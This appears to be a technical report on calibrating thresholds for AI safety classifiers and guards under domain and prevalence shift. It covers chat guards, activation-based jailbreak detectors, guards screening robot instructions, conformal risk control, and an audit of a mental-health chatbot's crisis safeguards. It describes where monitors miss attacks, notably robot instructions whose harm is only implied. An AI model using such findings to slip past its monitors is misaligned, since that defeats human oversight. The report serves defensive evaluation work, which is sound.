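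Resetting a threshold can also make a classifier worse. The prompted Llama model already had a suitable threshold, and replacing it with one based on ten pairs lowered the model's F1 from 0.83 to 0.75.

The same paper ran the guards, with their thresholds unchanged, on three sets of harmless prompts: everyday instructions, the safe half of XSTest, and prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

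| Classifier | Everyday instructions flagged | XSTest safe questions flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.1% | 5.6% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2% | 3.2% | 19% |
| Activation probe | 18% | 44% | 33% |

WildGuard raises fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard on XSTest but more on OR-Bench, even though both sets contain harmless prompts that look dangerous. An operator who chose between them using one set could easily pick the wrong guard for the other. False-alarm rates on both sets are probably much higher than on ordinary traffic.

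### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set thresholds on curated sets of instructions because these are easy to obtain. *Beyond AUROC* tests such thresholds on prompts from real users. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction set, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat.

Four of the five detectors in the study use the internal signals of the chatbot they protect. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unpredictable the wording is. The researchers ran each one with four chatbots, and these are the shares of benign ToxicChat prompts that it flagged:

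| Detector | What it measures | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Similarity to reference prompts, layer by layer | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | Activations related to refusal | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | Unpredictable wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

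Nineteen of the 20 rates exceed the 5% target. With only 200 calibration prompts, some overshoot by chance is likely, but the researchers calculate that it would rarely push a rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 are higher than that. On a second set of real-user prompts, from WildChat, the rate again exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations.

The number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the gap. With its threshold set on equally small samples from ToxicChat, MTK flagged fewer benign users than it did with the Dolly threshold. A few suspicious prompts don't explain the gap either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of an attack changed little. Some of the remaining "false alarms" on WildChat may be correct, because its benign labels were assigned automatically.

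The thresholds for MTK and the linear probe failed partly because both detectors use Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. Other Dolly prompts therefore get unusually low scores, and a threshold based on them is too low for prompts from other sources. But perplexity uses no reference prompts, and its threshold also failed in all four cases. Prompts from real users also seem to be less predictable than curated instructions.

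Thresholds set on either of the two real-user sets transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not exactly. An operator with no traffic of its own would therefore do better to set its initial threshold on public chat logs than on curated instructions like Dolly's.

Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rates back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. The study includes twelve groups of harmful prompts, each built with a different technique or by a different model. These are the average detection rates over the twelve groups:

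| Detector and chatbot | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 97% | 57% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 93% | 74% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 77% | 40% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 75% | 35% |

At the threshold where MTK catches 97% of attacks on Llama-2, it flags about 5% of Dolly's prompts but 24% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users. A developer who measured false alarms only on Dolly could therefore report a false-positive rate that does not hold for real users. With a threshold that brings the ToxicChat rate down to about 5%, MTK catches only 57% of attacks.

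### High AUROC with almost no recall

The averages over twelve groups also hide some near-total failures. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one group of 500 harmful prompts, but with the ToxicChat threshold it flagged only one of them, at a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The two-normal model predicts a recall of about 55% for that AUROC and false-positive rate.

The model fails here because it assumes harmful scores are as spread out as benign ones. Suppose instead that every harmful prompt in a group scores nearly the same, above 92% of benign prompts and below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. A threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts catches none of the group, while one that flags slightly more than 8% catches all of it.

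Similarly, on Llama-2, lowering MTK's threshold raised its false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and its recall for the same group from 11% to 100%. A threshold error much smaller than those in the transfer from Dolly can therefore determine whether a detector catches all attacks of one kind or almost none of them.

In 11 of the 16 combinations of four internal detectors and four chatbots, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a recall below 20% for at least one group of 50 or more prompts. With a stricter target of 1% false positives, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught 17% of attacks at that target.

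MTK's results also depend on the reference prompts it compares new prompts with. On Mistral, its recall for the same group ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers drew new reference prompts from the same sources, without changing the test prompts. They also replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with ones resembling that group, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, recall for the group rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven groups fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall for the group from 44% to 32% and the average for the others from 47% to 10%. An operator who updates a detector's reference data should measure both error rates again.

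All the attacks in the study were already public, and none was adapted to the detectors. The researchers also had to port GradSafe to three of the four chatbots and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, so the results are better evidence about thresholds than about which detector is best.

### Chat guards on robot instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. These models typically cannot refuse instructions, so an operator may rely on a separate guard to screen them. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether guards built for chat can do this.

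They used five tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on the stove, and had a language model write reasons for each request. As in Karne's study of chat requests, every harmful reason comes in three versions, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced as the goal. In the implied version of one stove request, the cat likes to settle on the stovetop and the owner wants to teach it not to. Each harmful reason also has a harmless counterpart of similar length. After checks by two language models, 51 sets of instructions remained.

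Karne and Balaji first set the guards' thresholds to flag 1% of benign WildChat prompts, as Karne had done for chat. At these thresholds, the guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions in which the harm was explicit, but at most 6% of those in which it was implied. They flagged none of the 51 harmless instructions, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the missed harmful ones.

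People could usually recognise the implied harm. Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, saw harmful intent in 82% of the sampled implied versions and 10% of the harmless ones. One of the two robot models carried out the task in about 95% of runs regardless of the reason given, so harmful instructions that went undetected were usually carried out.

Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds using 71 benign robot instructions from another dataset, allowing each guard to flag one of them (1.4%). The table compares the two thresholds. The AUROCs measure how well each guard separates the harmful instructions from their harmless counterparts.

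| Guard | Harm implied: AUROC | Flagged, chat threshold | Flagged, robot threshold | Harm stated as fact: AUROC | Flagged, chat threshold | Flagged, robot threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.84 | 6% | 27% | 0.98 | 33% | 84% |
| WildGuard | 0.95 | 0% | 33% | 0.98 | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.74 | 0% | 4% | 0.99 | 2% | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 0.96 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 | 0% | 47% |

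When the instruction states the harm as a fact, every guard separates harmful from benign instructions well, so most of the misses came from the threshold set on chat data. Resetting the threshold raised Llama Guard 3's catch rate from 33% to 84%. Qwen3Guard still caught only 14%, despite an AUROC of 0.99, but this result depends heavily on a single benign instruction. With a threshold that flagged one of the 71 benign instructions, the robot completed the harmful task without a flag in 85% of runs. Allowing one more benign instruction to be flagged cut this to 19%. The 95% interval for the 85% figure is 5% to 98%, so 71 benign instructions are far too few to set a threshold reliably at a 1% false-positive rate.

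Resetting the threshold helps less when the harm is only implied. When the threshold allowed one or two of the 71 benign instructions to be flagged, the robot still completed the task unflagged in 50% to 90% of runs, depending on the guard. Allowing seven false flags (10%) reduced this to between 13% and 62%, but Qwen3Guard then also flagged 13 of the 51 harmless instructions. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe improved its ranking of implied harm from 0.74 to 0.96, which suggests that it often detected something suspicious without labelling it "unsafe".

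The study covers only one simulated kitchen, and a language model wrote all the reasons, so the exact rates may not apply to real households. The study still shows that a domain shift can sharply reduce recall without raising the false-positive rate.

### A threshold with room to spare

A threshold can hold in a new domain if it starts with enough margin. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks medical summaries written by language models for omissions and unsupported claims. It doesn't look for harmful content, but its thresholds may also not hold when the documents change.

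To find omissions, a language model scores each sentence of the source document for how important it is and how likely it is to be missing from the summary. The system shows a sentence to the clinician if both scores reach their thresholds. Bedi and colleagues require that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's true omissions go unshown. Their procedure starts with thresholds that show almost everything and tightens them step by step until the calibration documents no longer give 95% confidence that the limit holds. The resulting thresholds are cautious, leaving an average of between 2% and 10% of omissions unshown on new documents from the same dataset.

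Bedi and colleagues then applied the thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four without recalibrating them. In 19 of the 20 transfers, the unshown share stayed within the 15% limit. In the exception, a transfer from one hospital system's discharge summaries to another set of hospital records, it was 15.5%. The researchers attribute this to the margin.

The two-normal model shows how a margin works and what it costs. Suppose an operator can accept a miss rate of 15%, and both means fall by 0.5 in the new domain:

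| Miss rate at home | Benign flagged at home | Miss rate in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (no margin) | 17% | 30% |
| 6% (with a margin) | 33% | Just under 15% |

The cautious threshold stays within the limit after the move, but at home it flags nearly twice as many benign items.

*CARE* also requires a lot of reviewing. Clinicians would have to review 26% of the source sentences for chest X-ray reports and 62% to 72% for the three datasets with the longest documents. The cautious thresholds required between 1.08 and 2.51 times as much reviewing as thresholds chosen to minimise work without any guarantee.

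These workloads are for thresholds applied to the same dataset they were set on. Bedi and colleagues call the transferred thresholds inefficient but don't report a workload for them. Thresholds set on doctor–patient conversations left only 5% of omissions in the hospital records unshown, compared with 10% for the records' own thresholds. This is probably because they showed clinicians more than the 62% of sentences that the records' own thresholds did.

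The count of 19 out of 20 also somewhat overstates how well the thresholds transfer. Four of the transfers were to chest X-ray reports, where the unshown share was at most 0.6% with any of the thresholds. These reports are short and have few omissions, and a document with no omissions counts as a perfect result.

The system's check for unsupported claims has a smaller margin, and one of its thresholds failed within a single dataset. The check may miss unsupported sentences in at most 15% of summaries. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on the shorter discharge records and tested it on the longer ones, the rate was 17.5%. Longer documents give the system more chances to miss something. If it has a 5% chance of missing each unsupported sentence, independently of the others, it will miss at least one in 14% of summaries with three such sentences and in 26% of those with six.

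A margin may also be too small if the new setting defines errors differently. The calibration labels came from GPT-5, so the researchers also tested the omission thresholds against the judgements of two clinicians. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, 6.7% of omissions were not shown according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other. The sample is small, but the thresholds and documents were the same for both clinicians, so the whole difference came from which omissions each considered important.

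## How can a threshold be corrected for a new domain?

The right correction depends on what has changed and what data the operator has. If only the prevalence differs, the operator just needs an estimate of the new prevalence. If the distribution of scores within a class has changed, the operator needs items from the new domain, and usually labels for some of them.

### When only the prevalence has changed

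Suppose a classifier's scores are well-calibrated probabilities on a benchmark where a share π₀ of the items is harmful, and the share in the new domain is π₁. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with score s is harmful are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(s\mid\text{harmful})}{P(s\mid\text{benign})}$$

The last factor is how much more often harmful items get that score than benign ones do. In a pure prevalence shift, each class keeps its distribution of scores, so this factor stays the same and only the odds of π change. Taking logarithms, with p₀ as the old probability and p₁ as the new one, gives

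$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\log\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}-\log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

On a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.90 means the odds of harm are 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, those odds are divided by 99, which gives 9 to 99, so the probability of harm is 9/108, or about 0.083.

The cost of errors then determines the threshold. If a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, flagging an item pays off when λp₁ exceeds 1 − p₁, which means odds above 1/λ. With λ = 10, the corrected probability has to exceed 1/11, or 0.091, so the item above just escapes a flag. The operator can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. Odds of 1 to 10 after the correction were odds of 9.9 to 1 before it, so the cut-off on the original score is 0.91. These are the cut-offs for other cases, again for a classifier calibrated on a half-harmful benchmark:

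| Cost of a miss (λ) | 10% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.05% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

At 1% prevalence, the usual cut-off of 0.5 is about right if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, because the severity of a miss offsets the rarity of harm. A modest error in the assumed prevalence has a fairly small effect on the cut-off. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, an operator who assumes 2% when the truth is 1% would set the cut-off at 0.83 instead of 0.91. The highest cut-offs, in the last column, are harder to use because few classifiers are calibrated well enough to distinguish 0.995 from 0.95.

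Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a theorem that gives the proportion of negative training examples with which a standard learning method will produce optimal decisions for given costs. But Elkan also argues that changing this proportion has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods produce, which is a reason to correct the scores or the threshold instead of retraining.

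### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

An operator who doesn't know the new prevalence can estimate it from unlabelled items. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) uses a method from Saerens and colleagues (2002) called expectation–maximisation, or EM. It starts with the old prevalence, corrects every score with the formula above, and takes the average corrected score as the new estimate. It then repeats the correction with each new estimate until the estimate stops changing.

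Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, and it gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. In the new domain, 180 of 1,000 items score 0.9 and the other 820 score 0.1. The average score is 0.24, so the estimated share of harmful items falls from 50% to 24%. Adjusting the original scores for each new estimate and averaging again gives 16%, then 13%, and the estimate settles at 10%. At that prevalence, an item that originally scored 0.9 has a 50% chance of being harmful.

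Other methods use the classifier's known error rates. Iqbal and colleagues mention one by Lipton and colleagues (2018) that works from a confusion matrix. With two classes, the flagged share q of all traffic is πT + (1−π)F, so

$$\pi=\frac{q-F}{T-F}$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and it flags 18% of items. The estimated prevalence is again (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%.

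Both methods assume that each class looks the same in the new domain as in the old one. When harm is rare, a small violation of this assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a classifier had a true-positive rate T = 0.90 and a false-positive rate F = 0.01 in the old domain, and the true prevalence in the new domain is 0.05%. If the false-positive rate there is 1.5%, the classifier flags 1.54% of traffic and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.61%, about twelve times the true value.

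Poor calibration also limits EM. Iqbal and colleagues tested EM on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of several options the caller supplies. They simulated prevalence shifts by resampling five labelled datasets, including HateXplain, a set of hateful and offensive posts. On HateXplain, Jev's average calibration error under shift was 0.271. EM without labels reduced it only to 0.254, while recalibrating on labelled development data before running EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of the error did not come from the shift, since Jev's calibration error was already 0.279 on the original test set.

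EM also needs an old prevalence to start from, and Jev has none because it wasn't trained on these tasks. Jev's average prediction on the development data was used instead, and this worked better than the true class shares. On a set of financial news, for example, the calibration error was 0.107 without a correction, 0.089 with EM based on Jev's average prediction, and 0.172 with EM based on the true shares. Jev favours some classes over others, and EM with the true shares corrects for that bias as if it were a change in prevalence.

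The study also reused a confidence threshold under shift. Averaged over many simulated shifts, the error rate among the items Jev was confident about barely changed, but in single cases it rose by up to 22 percentage points on HateXplain. An operator faces one particular shift, so a stable average does not rule out a large increase in errors. Real shifts may be worse, because resampling leaves the text within each class unchanged. Iqbal and colleagues describe their results as an optimistic case for this kind of correction.

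### Setting the threshold on benign traffic

An operator can control the false-positive rate in a new domain using only benign items from that domain. The operator runs the classifier on a sample of them and sets the threshold so that the share scoring above it equals the target false-positive rate. For a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the benign scores. This works even if the scores can't be read as probabilities. Karne and Balaji reset their guards' thresholds this way for robot instructions.

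When the target false-positive rate is low, the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring benign items, so it can vary widely from sample to sample. With 200 benign items and a 1% target, the operator might set the threshold at the third-highest score, so that two items exceed it. The true false-positive rate will then be between about 0.3% and 3.6% in 95% of such samples. With 2,000 items and 20 above the threshold, the range narrows to 0.65–1.5%.

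Operators often have plenty of traffic but no labels, and may set a threshold by treating all of it as benign. This causes little error when harmful content is very rare. In Lin and colleagues' chatbot data, however, 7.1% of prompts were toxic. A threshold that flags 1% of all prompts can catch at most 14% of the toxic ones (1/7.1), even if the classifier ranks every toxic prompt above every benign one. A better ranking makes the error larger, because more of the top 1% is harmful and the threshold is set further above where it should be. Labelling a small part of the sample solves this. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring item and work downwards until they have found as many benign items as the target false-positive rate allows, because the items below that point don't affect the threshold.

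Setting a threshold this way does not show how many harmful items the classifier misses, because measuring that rate requires harmful items. Even after such a reset, Qwen3Guard missed most of the robot instructions that stated a harm as fact.

### Temperature and affine scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides every log-odds by one number t, which the developer fits on labelled data. With t = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Moving scores closer to 0.5 in this way reduces overconfidence. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it does not change, and every other score stays on the same side of 0.5. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as before. This is why Hu could remove most of the overconfidence of the models in Safety-Flag without changing any of their decisions.

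*Affine scaling* also adds an offset b:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

The offset b in affine scaling can move items across 0.5. With t = 1 and b = −log 99 (about −4.6), affine scaling is exactly the prevalence correction from a benchmark where half the items are harmful to a domain where 1% are. A positive offset would help a guard whose scores are all too low, like Qwen3Guard on the regulatory cases in OmniCompliance.

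Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) compared the two on 30 medical image-classification tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They argue that a single parameter cannot correct a prevalence mismatch, because the correction must raise the scores of some classes and lower those of others. They therefore fit t and one offset per class on labelled development data, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one. For a move from 50% to 1% harmful, each harmful example would get a weight of 0.02 and each benign one 1.98. The operator needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no labels from the new setting.

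The researchers tested each classifier on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without recalibration, calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling did not fix this, but weighted affine scaling kept the error close to zero at every level of imbalance, even when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. With all mistakes weighted equally, it also reduced the average loss from decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. Cut-offs tuned on the balanced development data did not transfer to the imbalanced samples. Iqbal and colleagues found that temperature scaling had a similar weakness in text classifiers. Under simulated shift, calibration error rose more after temperature scaling than without it in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset.

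A tenfold imbalance in a two-class task still leaves 9% of items in the rarer class, far more than the share of harmful items in most traffic that safety classifiers screen. The images within each class also stayed the same. Godau and colleagues call validation on data from the new setting indispensable. An operator with labelled items from the new domain can fit t and b on those instead, which also corrects a uniform shift or stretch in the scores.

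### A separate correction for each group

A single threshold correction for all traffic may be too lenient for some kinds of item and too strict for others. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) show how large these differences can be in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Their detector learns only from safe text, which it clusters by the language model's internal activations. It then scores a new item by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, so unusual items get high scores.

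With Llama-3-8B, a single threshold that flagged 5% of safe items overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe items, and more than half in 7. The detector also gave high scores to harmless text from two unseen datasets. With this text included among the benign items, its AUROC was between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the language model.

The researchers then fitted a separate affine correction for each cluster. They used labels for 1% of the harmful items, 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 for their two main detectors. Separate corrections can raise AUROC because they can move all the items in one cluster above those in another, whereas a single affine correction with a positive slope keeps all items in the same order.

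This result probably overstates what an operator could achieve in a new domain. The one per cent sample still provided many labels, including about 600 from a single cluster that held more than 60,000 harmful items. The labelled harmful items also came from the same datasets as the test items. Between two and nine clusters held half of the harmful items, and between one and three other clusters held half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The correction may therefore have distinguished items by dataset more than by whether they were harmful.

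Groups can also be kinds of user or levels of difficulty. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer science questions only when they are confident enough, which raises the same problem of choosing a threshold as harm detection does. The researchers used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of those given. They then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. For one model, Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with the single threshold, and in none with a separate threshold for each level of difficulty. When they used another model's scores to define difficulty, it exceeded 10% in 31% of trials with the single threshold and 2% with separate ones.

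Separate thresholds for each group helped mostly by being stricter. Salem and colleagues compared their full method, which combines group thresholds with an overall one, to a single threshold set so that the system answered just as many questions. The two protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The practical advantage of group thresholds is that they set a safe level of strictness automatically. But they require enough labels in every group, which are difficult to get when harm is rare and the groups are small.

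### Conformal risk control

None of the methods so far guarantees an error rate. *Conformal risk control* does, under one assumption. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that read a model's output as the model produces it. To limit the false-positive rate to ε, the operator collects n benign items and chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

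$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where k is the number of those items that the threshold flags. (Schirmer and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the observed false-alarm rate.) The extra 1 allows for the next item, whose score is still unknown. With 200 benign items and a 1% limit, k can be at most 1. The simple quantile allowed two flags, and its true false-positive rate would average 3/201, or 1.5%. With fewer than 99 items, no threshold satisfies a 1% limit, even if it flags none of them.

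The procedure guarantees a false-positive rate of at most ε only on average over many fresh samples, so the rate could be higher for the one sample the operator has. A stricter version keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a 1% limit at 95% probability, this takes at least 299 benign items, and with only 299 the threshold must flag none of them. The same procedure can limit the miss rate if the calibration items are harmful instead of benign.

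The procedure assumes that the calibration items and the items in use are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the statistics. Random samples from the same traffic satisfy this. A change in prevalence alone doesn't break the limit on false alarms, because the limit is calculated only from benign items, and those look the same as before. A domain shift usually does break it, and nothing in the procedure detects this. In one of Salem and colleagues' experiments, a threshold with a 10% error limit produced 20% errors after the researchers changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 67% before.

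The method can also fail by accepting nothing. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and applied them to the easier science questions of ARC. For two of three models, the transferred threshold accepted no answers. When they transferred thresholds between two sets of open-ended questions, from NQ Open to TriviaQA, no strategy accepted any answers. In the same situation, a content filter that had to guarantee a low miss rate before letting posts through without review would send every post to a reviewer.

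Salem and colleagues attribute these failures to differences between the datasets, but their results suggest a simpler explanation. The two models that failed on the first transfer get more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, so no useful threshold could meet a 10% limit even on the original dataset. In the second transfer, calibrating only on labelled items from the new dataset also failed, which a mismatch between datasets can't explain.

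For the remaining model, Llama-3.1-8B, labels from the new dataset made a large difference. The table shows the share of ARC questions it answered under the same 10% limit:

| Labelled ARC questions | MMLU-Pro threshold | ARC labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29% | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 29% | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 29% | 56% | 36% |
| 500 | 29% | 70% | 42% |

Twenty-five labels from the new domain are too few to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, even with no errors. With 100 or more, the old data only made the threshold too cautious, so an operator with that many may do better calibrating on the new labels alone. An error limit of 1% would need many more labels.

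A classifier can keep false alarms within a guaranteed limit and still miss many harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues kept Llama Guard's false alarms within the limit on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, but its recall levelled off below 80%. On a different dataset, a classifier trained for that task had recall close to 100%.

### When labels should go into training instead

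Changing the threshold changes a classifier's operating point but not how it ranks items. If harmful and benign items get similar scores, the labels may be more useful for training a model than for setting a threshold. Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev, which uses none. On HateXplain, Jev scored only 0.51 macro-F1. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, overtook it with between 100 and 250 training labels. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 100 labels beat it by 7 points. These results held when the researchers also had to choose the training settings within the same label budget.

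On a dataset of 150 types of request to a digital assistant, Jev's macro-F1 was 0.98, and DeBERTa did not clearly overtake it even with almost 15,000 labels. Training labels therefore seem most worthwhile where the existing classifier is weak. An operator can check whether it is weak by calculating AUROC, or recall at an acceptable false-positive rate, on a few hundred labelled items from the new domain. If the operator then trains a new model, they need to keep some of those items out of training to set its threshold.

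The table compares the corrections. None of them repairs poor ranking, except that separate corrections can fix the order of items between groups.

| Method | What it assumes | Labels needed | Failure it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Calibrated scores, and each class looks as before | None, if the new prevalence is known | A change in how items look or in what counts as harmful |
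| EM estimate of prevalence | The same | None, but needs unlabelled items from the new domain | Domain shift, which it mistakes for a change in prevalence |
| Quantile of benign traffic | Later benign items resemble the sample | Hundreds or thousands of benign items, with labels at least for the highest-scoring | A high miss rate |
| Temperature scaling | Confidence is wrong by one constant factor | Items of both classes | Wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5 |
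| Affine scaling | One shift and one stretch suit all items | Items of both classes, from the new domain if the scores have moved | Groups that need different corrections |
| Calibration per group | The groups are stable and easy to identify | Items of both classes in each important group | Poor ranking within a group |
| Conformal risk control | Calibration items and later items are exchangeable | Items of the class whose errors it limits, at least 99 for a 1% limit | Weak scores, which leave it accepting or catching very little |

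## How can errors be measured in deployment when harm is rare?

An operator can measure a classifier's error rates on real traffic by having people label a random sample of it. The difficulty is how large the sample must be. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n benign items is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

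If a classifier makes no errors on n items, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms.

The miss rate is much harder to measure. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about ten harmful ones. If the classifier misses one of those ten, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 2% to 40%. To measure a miss rate of 10% to within 5 points, the operator needs about 140 harmful items, which means labelling about 140,000 randomly sampled items.

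### What reviewing the flags can and cannot show

False alarms are easier to measure than missed harms because they are all among the flagged items. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 100,000 messages, and reviewers read those 50 and find that 30 are benign. Since nearly all of the 100,000 messages are benign, the false-positive rate is about 0.03%.

The same review doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the items the classifier didn't flag. Suppose the classifiers at two services each flag 1,000 items, 600 of them harmful. One classifier misses 50 harmful items and the other misses 5,400, so their recalls are 92% and 10%, but the review gives the same result at both services. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. When mostly people with a positive screening result get the definitive test, the screening test seems to miss fewer cases than it does.

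### Sampling by score band

A cheaper way to find misses is to sample more heavily where they are likely. The operator divides traffic into bands by classifier score, labels a random sample from each band, and scales the results up to the size of the band. If band b has N_b items, and reviewers find h_b harmful ones among the n_b they read, the estimated recall is

$$\hat T=\frac{\sum_{b\ \text{flagged}}N_b\,h_b/n_b}{\sum_{\text{all }b}N_b\,h_b/n_b}$$

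Here is an invented example with a million messages and a threshold of 0.8:

| Score | Messages | Read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above (flagged) | 2,000 | 500 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 8,000 | 500 | 15 | 240 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 600/1,020, or 59%. Without scaling, it would seem to be 150/167, or 90%, because reviewers read a quarter of the flagged messages but only about one in 400 of the others. A simple random sample of 3,000 messages would have contained about three harmful ones.

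The estimate is least certain in the lowest score band. Finding no harmful messages in a sample of 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which in a band of 900,000 allows for 2,700 harmful messages. Recall could then be as low as 16%. To bring that bound down to 100 messages, reviewers would have to read 27,000 from this band alone. Sampling by score band therefore works well for harmful items that the classifier gives intermediate scores, but poorly for those it scores very low. A second detector that works differently can search the lowest band for messages to review.

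### An audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a second detector to audit Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth received research funding from it. The paper says the funders had no role in the analysis.

Ash has two safeguards. The conversational model is trained to recognise risk and offer a crisis line. A separate safety classifier checks the user's messages in two stages. A small model tuned for high recall flags messages, and a language model then reviews what was flagged. When the classifier confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

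The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

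| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the judge's threshold in December because the September setting had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading. To check the stricter setting, they looked at the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. None was a failure, which puts an upper bound of about 0.9% on the failure rate in that group.

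All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash talked the user out of cutting without offering any resources.

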